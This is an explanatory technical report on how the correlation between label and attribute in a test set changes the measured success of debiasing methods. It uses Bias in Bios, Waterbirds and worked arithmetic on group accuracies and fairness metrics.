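# How the correlation in a test set changes the apparent success of a debiasing method

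## Labels, attributes and the four kinds of evaluation split

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, which it learns to do from examples people have already sorted. Those examples often contain accidental regularities, which researchers call spurious correlations. For example, if most photographs of ducks in a collection also show water, a classifier can get most of the ducks right by detecting water, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. A spurious correlation holds in the training data but has no bearing on what the category means, so it may weaken or even reverse in data the classifier receives later.

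Debiasing methods aim to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation between a category and an irrelevant property by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. Researchers test a method by comparing its classifier with a baseline, the same model trained without debiasing. The result depends heavily on how strongly the property is correlated with the category in the test data, and a method that beats the baseline on one test set can lose to it on another drawn from the same pool of examples.

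### Two data sets

The label, y, is what a classifier is meant to predict. An attribute, a, is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but should not drive the prediction.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a registered nurse", and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The occupation is the label. The classifier receives each biography without its opening sentence, because that sentence states the occupation. The attribute is gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from the pronouns. They acknowledge that limiting gender to two values is a simplification. Occupations differ widely in their share of women. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation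 of Predictive Fairness*, count 11,189 women among the 12,316 nurses in the training data (90.8%) and 1,308 women among the 8,829 surgeons (14.8%). A classifier choosing between nurse and surgeon can therefore often choose correctly by checking only for the word "she".

The other data set, Waterbirds, is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is either waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (all other birds). The attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Because they composed the images, Sagawa and colleagues could choose how often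 each type of bird appears on each background, which isn't possible with biographies of real nurses.

Both attributes help predict the label in the training data. Using gender is mainly a fairness problem, since recruiters might use such a classifier to find candidates. The classifier also shouldn't rely on the background, because the next batch of photographs may have different backgrounds.

### Groups and the agreement rate

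A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. The table shows the groups for Waterbirds and for only the nurse and surgeon biographies. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 4,795 training images for Waterbirds, with 3,498 in the largest group and 56 in the smallest. The other two group sizes follow from the 95% rule.

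| Data set | Group | Training examples | Follows the training link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | nurse, woman | 11,189 | yes (agreeing) |
| Biographies | nurse, man | 1,127 | no (conflicting) |
| Biographies | surgeon, woman | 1,308 | no (conflicting) |
| Biographies | surgeon, man | 7,521 | yes (agreeing) |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, water | 1,057 | yes (agreeing) |
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | 56 | no (conflicting) |
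| Waterbirds | landbird, water | 184 | no (conflicting) |
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | yes (agreeing) |

Agreeing groups follow the link between label and attribute that holds in training, and conflicting groups do not. The agreement rate ρ is the share of examples in a data set that belong to agreeing groups. It is 0.95 for the Waterbirds training data and 0.88 for the nurses and surgeons data (18,710 of 21,145 examples).

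The agreement rate translates easily into the usual correlation coefficient when both variables are balanced. Write y = +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, and a = +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. If nurses make up half of the examples and women also make up half, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is simply the average of the product ya. That product is +1 in the agreeing groups and −1 in the conflicting ones, which gives

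corr(y, a) = ρ · (+1) + (1 − ρ) · (−1) = 2ρ − 1.

When the label and the attribute are both balanced, an agreement rate of 0.95 means a correlation of 0.9, a rate of 0.5 means no correlation, and a rate of 0.05 means a correlation of −0.9. Without balance, the formula is only approximate. The nurses and surgeons are close to balanced, and their true correlation is 0.76, while the formula gives 0.77. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, and its true correlation is 0.87, while the formula gives 0.90. The formula can be badly wrong when the data is very unbalanced. If 90% of the examples are nurses and 90% are women, with no connection between the two, the agreement rate is 0.82 and the formula gives 0.64, but the true correlation is zero.

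The same terms apply when there are more than two labels. With 28 occupations and two genders, there are 56 groups, and a biography agrees if its subject has the gender that is more common in that occupation. This distinction means little for journalists, because 49.5% of them are women.

Papers do not use the symbol ρ consistently. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of agreeing examples, as this report does. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of conflicting examples, so its ρ of 0.05 describes the same degree of bias as a ρ of 0.95 in this report.

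### The four splits

In *SpurBreast*, which presents a data set of breast MRI scans with deliberate spurious correlations, Won et al. (2025) describe the usual way to divide data. Researchers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to tune settings and choose between models, and the test set to measure the final result on new data.

For spurious correlations, the important property of each split is its mix of groups. Yang and colleagues write the training data as P_train = Σ α_g P_g and the test data as P_test = Σ β_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, and α_g and β_g are the group's shares of the training and test data. Landbirds over water, for example, have the same distribution in every mixture, and only their share changes. Different choices of β give the three kinds of test split.

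A correlated split has the same link between label and attribute as the training data. It measures how well the classifier will do on new data that resemble the training data. The original test set of Bias in Bios is an example. De-Arteaga and colleagues split the biographies within each occupation and preserved the gender ratio, so 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set are women, almost the same share as in the training set. In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that testing only on such data is standard practice and can mislead, because using the attribute also improves a classifier's results on the test set.

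In an uncorrelated split, label and attribute are independent, so the score measures how well the classifier recognises the label when the attribute is no help. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses a split with the same number of examples for every combination of label and attribute. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each bird type appears over water and half over land, so bird type and background are also independent, but there are more birds of one type than the other, so the four groups are not all the same size.

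An anti-correlated split reverses the training link, so that most nurses are men and most surgeons are women. The attribute now points to the wrong answer, so the split measures how much relying on it harms performance. Gowda and colleagues take a poor score here as a sign that the classifier relies on the attribute, and a good score as confirmation that debiasing has worked. The first inference is sound if the same classifier does well on the correlated split. The second is weaker because a method can over-correct, producing a classifier that uses the attribute in the direction opposite to the training link instead of ignoring it. Such a classifier would treat "he" as evidence for nurse and do very well on this split. It would fail a stricter criterion that Gowda and colleagues also offer, which is similar performance on all of these splits.

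The validation split is held-out data for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and it may have any of these three links. The link affects which version of a model is chosen for testing. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set in which each bird type appears equally often on each background, but they stress that in a typical application the validation set would be a random subset of the skewed training data. Won et al. put the correlation into both the training and validation data and keep it out of the test set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also keep a strong link in the validation data, because they say practitioners in fields such as medical imaging seldom have anything better. A reported score should therefore be accompanied by the agreement rates for both the validation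 and test data.

### What other literatures call them

Delzer and Bender complain that several research communities work on this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias among these names. The names of the splits also vary.

| Split | Causal and medical work | Image debiasing | Distribution shift |
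|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | confounded | biased, or bias-aligned | in-distribution |
| Uncorrelated | unconfounded | unbiased | out-of-distribution |
| Anti-correlated | reverse-confounded | bias-conflicting | out-of-distribution |

Some of these matches are loose, but Gowda and colleagues' terms "confounded", "unconfounded" and "reverse-confounded" correspond exactly. Their paper also includes an "unseen" test set, in which the attribute has a value that doesn't appear in the training data, such as X-rays from a third hospital when the training data came from two.

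Strictly, "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" describe single examples and mean the same as agreeing and conflicting. Nam and colleagues create their bias-conflicting test set by deleting every agreeing example from the unbiased one, which leaves an agreement rate of zero. With two labels, this is the most extreme reversal possible, since every nurse is a man and every surgeon is a woman. The reversal is much milder in another common test bed, which has ten digits in ten colours. Each digit still appears in nine colours, so an image's colour rules out one digit but gives little information about the rest.

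"Out-of-distribution" covers any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. The term does not specify whether the link is absent or reversed, and the two cases can favour different methods. Han and colleagues use "anti-stereotypical" for a reversed link in the training data. They vary the proportion of women among nurses in that data from 90% through 50% to 10% and keep the test set fixed. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) distinguishes "biased", "unbiased" and "shifted bias" data. In "shifted bias" data, the attribute goes with different labels than it did in training, but the link need not be exactly reversed.

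### Families of debiasing method

Most debiasing methods belong to one of four families. Two of these families act on the representation, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input and that its last layer uses to predict the label.

Rebalancing changes how much each group counts in training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) do this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by discarding examples from the larger groups or by giving more weight to examples from the smaller ones. With two equally common labels and an agreement rate of 0.95, the weighting formula of De Moura Matos and colleagues gives each agreeing example a weight of 0.53 and each conflicting example a weight of 10.

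The baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all training examples. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains for the worst group by minimising the average error of whichever group currently has the highest. The group of every training example must therefore be known, but not the groups of the test examples.

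Adversarial removal adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the representation. The main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary fail. If this succeeds, the representation no longer contains the attribute in a form the adversary can use.

Projection removes the attribute from an existing representation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction that classifier used, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can do better than always guessing the more common value. A new last layer then learns to predict the label from what remains.

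### Scores

Every commonly used score combines the accuracies on the separate groups. A hypothetical classifier might have accuracies of 96% on women nurses, 70% on men nurses, 80% on women surgeons and 94% on men surgeons.

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right. It equals the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by that group's share of the test set. If the groups have the same shares as in the training data, the imaginary classifier has an average accuracy of 92.9%. On Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracy on each of the four groups in their uncorrelated test set by that group's share of the training data, so their "average accuracy" estimates the score on a correlated split. *Sebra* (2025) uses the same weighting but calls the result in-distribution accuracy.

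Mean accuracy over groups, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy, weights every group equally and is 85% in the example. It is also the average accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size. Class-balanced accuracy instead weights the labels equally and keeps the mix of attributes within each label.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, here the 70% for men who are nurses. It doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, but a small group makes it noisy. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the attribute. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* notes that its test set contains 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond.

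The gap in true positive rate is the usual score for the biographies. The true positive rate for an occupation and a gender is the proportion of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier assigns to it, which is just the accuracy on one group. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtract the rate for one gender from the rate for the other. In the example, women minus men, the gap is +26 percentage points for nurses and −14 for surgeons. To get one figure for all occupations, Han and colleagues square the gaps, average the squares and take the root:

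GAP = √( (1/C) Σ_y (TPR_{y,woman} − TPR_{y,man})² ),

where C is the number of occupations. This gives about 21 points for the imaginary classifier. Squaring prevents a gap in favour of women in one occupation from cancelling a gap in favour of men in another. It also discards the sign, so a classifier that over-corrects can have the same GAP as one that follows the stereotype.

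## Why the score depends on the test set: the arithmetic

Take a trained classifier and leave it unchanged. Suppose also that each group keeps the same character from one test set to the next, so that the women nurses in every test set are random draws from one population. The classifier then has a fixed accuracy A_g on each group g. With β_g again standing for group g's share of the test data, the average accuracy is

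accuracy = Σ_g β_g · A_g.

The score can therefore change when only the shares change, even though the classifier treats every single example exactly as before.

The formula becomes simpler when half of the examples have each label and half have each attribute value. Nurses then make up half of the test set, and so do women. Both halves contain the women nurses, so what remains of each must be equal in size: there are as many men who are nurses as women who are surgeons. The two conflicting groups are thus equally large, and so are the two agreeing groups. Write A_agree for the mean accuracy on the agreeing groups and A_conflict for the mean accuracy on the conflicting groups. Then

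accuracy(ρ) = ρ · A_agree + (1 − ρ) · A_conflict.

The score is a linear function of the agreement rate ρ, with slope A_agree − A_conflict. Its graph is the simplest case of a shift curve, which plots a classifier's score against the strength of the correlation in the test data. The line rises steeply for a classifier that relies on the attribute, falls for one that over-corrects, and is flat for one that does equally well on both kinds of group.

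If the labels or attribute values are unbalanced, the score can change while ρ stays the same. The imaginary classifier from the discussion of scores, with 70% accuracy on men nurses and 80% on women surgeons, scores 85% when the four groups are the same size. If men nurses make up four fifths of the conflicting examples, it scores 83.5%, although ρ is still 0.5. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing text classifiers, avoids this problem by making each label and each attribute value half of every test split.

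Anyone who has measured the four group accuracies on one test set can also use the formula to calculate the score for any other mix of groups without testing again, as Sagawa and colleagues do for Waterbirds.

### Three classifiers on three splits

Two straight lines can cross, and when they do, the two classifiers swap places. The table shows three hypothetical classifiers on balanced test sets.

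| Classifier | Agreeing groups | Conflicting groups | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 60% | **93.3%** | 77.5% | 61.8% |
| Debiased | 88% | 82% | 87.7% | **85.0%** | 82.3% |
| Over-corrected | 65% | 92% | 66.4% | 78.5% | **90.7%** |

The baseline's score on the correlated split, for example, is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60 = 93.3. Each classifier wins one split.

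The baseline scores 7 points higher than the debiased classifier on the agreeing groups and 22 points lower on the conflicting groups, so their overall scores are equal when 7ρ = 22(1 − ρ), at ρ = 22/29, or about 0.76. The debiased classifier scores 23 points higher than the over-corrected one on the agreeing groups and 10 points lower on the conflicting groups, so they tie when 23ρ = 10(1 − ρ), at ρ = 10/33, or about 0.30. The baseline therefore scores highest when ρ is above about 0.76, the debiased classifier when ρ is between about 0.30 and 0.76, and the over-corrected classifier when ρ is below about 0.30.

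In general, if one classifier leads by d_agree on the agreeing groups and the other leads by d_conflict on the conflicting groups, they tie at

ρ* = d_conflict / (d_agree + d_conflict).

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse as the agreement rate changes only if each is better on one kind of group, because a classifier that is better on both kinds scores higher at every agreement rate. Experiments with real classifiers have produced such reversals.

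The baseline and the over-corrected classifier tie at ρ = 0.52, very close to the uncorrelated split. A researcher who compared only these two classifiers on the uncorrelated split would report that debiasing raised accuracy by one point, even though the over-corrected classifier gets more than a third of the agreeing examples wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of group would reveal the problem.

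If the two groups of each kind have equal accuracy, worst-group accuracy is 60% for the baseline, 82% for the debiased classifier and 65% for the over-corrected one, whatever the test set. Worst-group accuracy cannot replace average accuracy, though, because someone who plans to use a classifier on data with ρ = 0.95 may also need to know the overall error rate to expect.

### Scores that depend on the mix of groups

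The examples a score counts determine whether it changes with the mix. The true positive rate for women nurses counts only women nurses, so adding or removing other people has no effect on it. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For the label "nurse", it counts everyone the classifier labels a nurse, including misclassified surgeons, so it depends on how many nurses and surgeons the test set contains.

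For people of one gender, let p be the prevalence of nurses, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, which is the share of surgeons whom the classifier calls nurses. Among all people of that gender, the classifier correctly calls a share t·p nurses and wrongly calls a share f·(1 − p) nurses. Bayes' rule gives

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)).

Suppose t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 for both women and men. In a balanced test set with ρ = 0.9, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses. Precision is then 0.72/0.73 = 0.99 for women and 0.08/0.17 = 0.47 for men. If half of each group are nurses, precision is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 for both. The table gives each score as women / men.

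| Score | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.99 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.47 / 0.99 |
| Share called nurses | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.81 |

This classifier is 85% accurate overall in all three columns, and it makes errors at the same rates for women and men. But its precision differs between women and men by 52 points on the correlated split, and by the same amount in the opposite direction on the anti-correlated split.

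Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the same relation as

f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · t.

If prevalence differs between two populations, a classifier that makes any false positives cannot have the same precision, false positive rate f and true positive rate t for both. Chouldechova applies this to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for both groups at the usual cutoffs, so its error rates had to differ. Resampling the test data to match the prevalences would make it possible to equalise all three measures, but the conflict would return when courts used the score on real defendants.

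Demographic parity requires the classifier to make positive predictions equally often for each attribute value. In the balanced example, the difference between women and men is (2ρ − 1)(t − f), or 0.56 at ρ = 0.9. It is zero only if ρ = 0.5 or t = f, and when t = f the predictions carry no information about occupation. Even a perfect classifier has a difference of 0.8 at ρ = 0.9, because it calls 90% of the women and 10% of the men nurses. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove for linear models that when label and attribute are linked, the best classifier's predictions are independent of the attribute among examples with the same label, but not across all examples. Failing demographic parity on a correlated split is therefore no evidence that a classifier uses the attribute.

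The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also depends on prevalence. The curve plots precision against the true positive rate as the threshold for a positive prediction varies. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate instead, and the area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive

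AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(s)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(y = 0) · E[FPR(s) / P(score > s)],

where s is the score of a randomly chosen positive example, FPR(s) is the false positive rate with s as the threshold, and E is the average over such examples. The share of negatives, P(y = 0), appears only in the second formula. If the scores are random, FPR(s) equals P(score > s), and the AUPRC is simply the prevalence. At ρ = 0.9, random guessing thus gets an AUPRC of 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, while its AUROC is 0.5 for both.

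This matters for choosing models as well as for reporting results. McDermott and colleagues simulated repeated small changes to a model's scores in two populations with prevalences of 5% and 1%. When they kept the changes that most improved the overall AUPRC, the AUROC rose in the 5% population and fell in the 1% population. When they selected by overall AUROC instead, the AUROC rose in both populations.

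These scores are stable only when computed within a group. The true positive rate for all nurses is an average of the rates for women and men, weighted by their shares among nurses, so it changes with ρ if the two rates differ. The AUROC for a whole test set can also change with ρ if the classifier uses the attribute.

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) finds that the difference in true positive rates is more sensitive to class imbalance than the difference in accuracy, which seems to contradict this division. But the paper lists all 553,270,671 ways in which predictions on 56 examples can turn out, and examines how the spread of possible scores changes with the group shares, rather than following one classifier with fixed rates. If the test set has one positive example for each attribute value, each true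 positive rate can only be 0 or 1, so their difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. A group's underlying rate doesn't depend on its size, but the estimate of that rate becomes very coarse when the group is small.

### Why using the attribute can be optimal

The baseline scores higher on the correlated split because the attribute is evidence about the label as long as the correlation holds. A classifier that discards this evidence makes more errors.

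In a balanced set of biographies with ρ = 0.9, the odds that a woman is a nurse are 9 to 1. Suppose that, pronouns aside, the wording depends on the person's occupation and not on gender. If a woman's biography has wording that is four times as likely for a surgeon as for a nurse, the odds that she is a nurse fall to 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. A classifier that ignores gender would predict "surgeon" and be wrong about 69% of such women.

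On the uncorrelated split (ρ = 0.5), the initial odds are even, and "surgeon" is right 80% of the time for the same wording. On an anti-correlated split with ρ = 0.1, the initial odds are 1 to 9, and "surgeon" is right 97% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore depends on the split. At ρ = 0.9, it follows the stereotype unless the wording favours the other occupation by more than 9 to 1. At ρ = 0.5, it ignores gender. At ρ = 0.1, it uses gender in the opposite direction, as an over-corrected classifier does.

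Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, turn this reasoning into a method. They assume that the inputs x within each group have the same distribution in training and testing, so that only the group shares differ. The best prediction for the test data then comes from

P_test(y, a | x) ∝ P_train(y, a | x) · P_test(y, a) / P_train(y, a).

The method divides out each group's share of the training data and multiplies by its share of the test data. It then sums the results over the attribute values to get the probability of each label. The test shares are usually unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled test inputs.

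One experiment used chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute. The models were trained on data with a strong link between the two and tested on 21 mixtures, ranging from a perfect link to a perfectly reversed one. The ordinary model's AUROC declined steadily as the test data moved away from the training data. Models designed to ignore sex had nearly flat curves. The adapted model's curve was U-shaped, meeting the flat curves where there was no link and rising above them elsewhere. Sex was useful whenever it was linked to the disease, in either direction, as long as the model was adapted to that direction.

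A debiased model may therefore lose accuracy on a correlated split only because it no longer uses this evidence. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain this way why their debiased review classifiers were somewhat less accurate on test data that resembled the training data. But a model could also lose accuracy because the method removed relevant information along with the attribute. The correlated split cannot separate the two explanations. The uncorrelated split is more informative, because the attribute doesn't help there, while losing information about the label still lowers accuracy.

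"Optimal" here means only that the classifier makes the fewest errors overall. Most of those errors affect men who are nurses and women who are surgeons, which may be unacceptable in recruitment even if average accuracy is high. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment can rule out using such attributes.

The same trade-off exists when the outcome is a number. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an outcome Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unobserved. Another variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, has no effect on Y but contains information about C₁. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. The best linear prediction from C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If someone then adds noise with variance δ² to X and keeps the old coefficients, the error becomes 1.5 + δ²/4, which is worse than using C₂ alone once δ²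 exceeds 2. Zuo and Wang conclude that no fixed set of inputs is best under every shift.

### Predictors that the attribute cannot affect

A flat line requires equal accuracy on the agreeing and conflicting groups, and causal assumptions can guarantee that equality. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its prediction for an example would have been the same had the attribute been different and everything else unchanged. For a biography, this means the predictor gives the same prediction for the actual text as for the text that would have been written if the subject had been of the other gender.

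Tan and colleagues prove that the risk of such a predictor, meaning its average loss, stays constant when P(y | a) changes, as long as the overall label shares P(y) do not. The core of the argument is short. Under their conditions, the prediction ŷ is independent of the attribute among examples with the same label, so the risk is

risk = Σ_y P(y) Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | y) · loss(ŷ, y).

P(y | a) does not appear in this expression. In terms of groups, the model is as accurate on women nurses as on men nurses, and as accurate on women surgeons as on men surgeons, so A_agree and A_conflict are equal.

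The conditions for this result depend on how the data arise. The result holds if the label influences the input, as when a person's occupation shapes their biography. It can also hold if the input influences the label, as when the text of a product review determines whether readers vote it helpful, but only under two further conditions. First, changing the attribute must not change the label. Second, once the attribute and the part of the input it doesn't affect are known, the rest of the input must give no further information about the label. Veitch and colleagues call the link between the attribute and the label purely spurious when this second condition holds.

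Veitch and colleagues had earlier proved that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the training data also has the lowest risk among invariant predictors on the test data. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy loss if the causal structure and P(y) stay the same. When the label influences the input, no further condition is needed. When the input influences the label, the link must be purely spurious. If that link comes from a hidden common cause rather than from how the data were selected, the relevant part of the input and the hidden cause must also have separate, additive effects on the label.

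Neither result guarantees that an invariant predictor is a good one. A classifier that always answers "nurse" is invariant, and it scores 50% on every balanced test set. Veitch and colleagues also show that an invariant predictor can lose information that is useful however the label and the attribute are correlated. Suppose the input is 1 only when both the label and the attribute are 1. An input of 1 then always proves that the label is 1, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the input because the attribute affects it.

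For purely spurious links, they prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over all the shifts they consider, provided every attribute value occurs with more than one label. This is because, as with the crossing lines, any predictor that beats it when label and attribute are positively correlated does worse when the correlation is negative.

Nobody can observe how a text would have read with a different attribute, so Veitch and colleagues train models to satisfy the independence that counterfactual invariance implies, though this independence doesn't guarantee invariance. Tan and colleagues call counterfactual invariance something of an ideal, because the features of a text that indicate the label may be impossible to separate from those that indicate the attribute.

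### When removing the attribute can help at all

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask when it is worth removing the attribute from a representation, as adversarial removal does. They argue that researchers use these methods for three purposes without always saying which. Some want equal rates of some kind across attribute values, even if the model becomes less accurate. Others want the best performance for each population on test data that resemble the training data. A third group wants a model trained on biased data to work on unbiased data.

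Jones and colleagues divide the input into features that come from the condition the label records and features that come from the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the attribute's features don't help predict the label once the condition's features are known. Their two goals for removing the attribute are that removal be effective and harmless. It is effective if it eliminates information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if, on the test data, the new representation contains as much information about the label as the full input does.

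Their proof that no method can meet both goals when training and test data have the same distribution goes as follows:

1. Removal can be effective only if ordinary training would have kept the attribute features. Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training keeps only what helps to predict the label. The attribute features must then have been helpful, so the training data are biased.
2. Removal leaves a representation that depends only on the label features. It can be harmless only if the attribute features add nothing on the test data, so the test data are unbiased.
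3. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

On a correlated split, removing the attribute should therefore reduce accuracy, and a benchmark with only that kind of split cannot show the benefit of removal. The assumption in step 1 is the weakest part of the proof, because a model with too little training data may use the attribute even when it doesn't help. Removal could then improve results on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained to convergence on large data sets.

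They tested their claims on five sets of medical images, with 11 combinations of data set and attribute and 660 training runs. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions. In the first they blurred half of the positive images from one population, in the second they dropped half, and in the third they labelled half negative. When both training and test data were unaltered, adversarial removal matched the baseline or did worse. They did not test on data with the same bias as the training data, so they checked only the unbiased half of the argument.

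When the training data was biased and the test set was not, removal helped only if the bias came from blurring and a classifier could easily recognise the attribute in the images. When the attribute was hard to recognise, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both populations. By the paper's argument, removal can help only when the test set is unbiased, but an unbiased test set is far from sufficient.

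Dropping cases is the alteration closest to changing ρ, and removing attribute information gave little benefit there. A result from Reimers and colleagues may explain why. If label and attribute are linked in the training data, even the ideal classifier's predictions are correlated with the attribute, so a method that forces complete independence also discards information about the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with a method that requires independence only among examples with the same label. Dropping half of one population's positive cases also creates a much weaker bias than the 95% link in Waterbirds, and Jones and colleagues think removal is more likely to help when the bias is strong.

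### When group accuracies do not stay fixed

The arithmetic assumes that A_g is the same on every split. Apart from sampling error, this holds if researchers build the splits by drawing at random within each group from one pool of examples. It can fail when the test data come from somewhere else, because the examples within a group may differ.

Jones and colleagues give two medical examples. Doctors may diagnose a disease later in one sex, so that it looks more severe in that sex's X-rays. Hospitals may also label images by different rules. If such differences change between the training and test data, accuracy on "women with the disease" can change even though the group has the same name and makes up the same share of the data.

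A group's accuracy can also change when the mix of smaller groups within it changes. Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of women who are hospital nurses and 90% of women who are school nurses. Its accuracy on women nurses is 96.4% if four fifths of them work in hospitals and 91.6% if only one fifth do. The decomposition still works if we treat each smaller group as a separate group. Sun and colleagues similarly note that their method's assumption becomes more plausible as the attribute covers more sources of variation. But each added source requires more annotation and makes the groups smaller.

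Sometimes the classifier itself changes with the test set. The adapted model of Sun and colleagues adjusts to each test set, which is why its curve is U-shaped rather than straight. In an experiment on income data, Brzezinski and colleagues trained new classifiers for every class ratio, so their curves combine the effects of different test data and different training data. Researchers who choose a model separately for each split, using validation data with the same correlation as that split, may also be comparing different classifiers.

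## How correlated, uncorrelated and anti-correlated test sets are built

To keep the group accuracies fixed, researchers usually build all their test sets by subsampling one pool. They randomly select examples from each group in the numbers needed to give the groups the desired proportions.

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, developed the procedure for text classifiers. One of their classifiers uses a Twitter user's messages to predict whether the user lives in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the attribute. They choose a value b for P(y = 1 | a = 1), which is the share of New Yorkers among the men in this example. The training and test data can have different values of b, but P(y) and P(a) must be the same in both. They vary only which examples they select and leave the labels unchanged. In their experiments, b ranged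 from 0.1 to 0.9 in both sets, and they averaged the accuracy over five draws for each pair of values. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) uses the same constraints, and Tan and colleagues' toolkit contains a recent version of the procedure.

### The procedure step by step

1. Divide the people who supplied the examples into a training pool, a validation pool and a test pool.
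2. Count the examples n_g of each group g in the test pool.
3. Choose each group's target share β_g. If each label and each attribute value is to make up half of the test set, each agreeing group gets ρ/2 and each conflicting group gets (1 − ρ)/2.
4. Find the largest possible total N. Group g cannot supply more than n_g examples, so N · β_g ≤ n_g must hold for every group. The largest total is therefore the smallest of the ratios n_g / β_g.
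5. Draw N · β_g examples at random from each group without replacement, so that no example appears twice.
6. Repeat the draw with several random seeds and average the scores.

As an example, the pool can be the nurses and surgeons in the Bias in Bios training data, as counted by Han and colleagues. At ρ = 0.9, each agreeing group should make up 45% of the test set and each conflicting group 5%. There are enough women nurses for a test set of 11,189/0.45 = 24,864 examples, enough men surgeons for 7,521/0.45 = 16,713, enough men nurses for 1,127/0.05 = 22,540 and enough women surgeons for 1,308/0.05 = 26,160. The men surgeons run out first, which limits the test set to 16,713 examples. The table gives the results for all three splits, rounded down to whole examples.

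| Split | Each agreeing group | Each conflicting group | Total | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, ρ = 0.9 | 7,521 | 835 | 16,712 | 79% |
| Uncorrelated, ρ = 0.5 | 1,127 | 1,127 | 4,508 | 21% |
| Anti-correlated, ρ = 0.1 | 125 | 1,127 | 2,504 | 12% |

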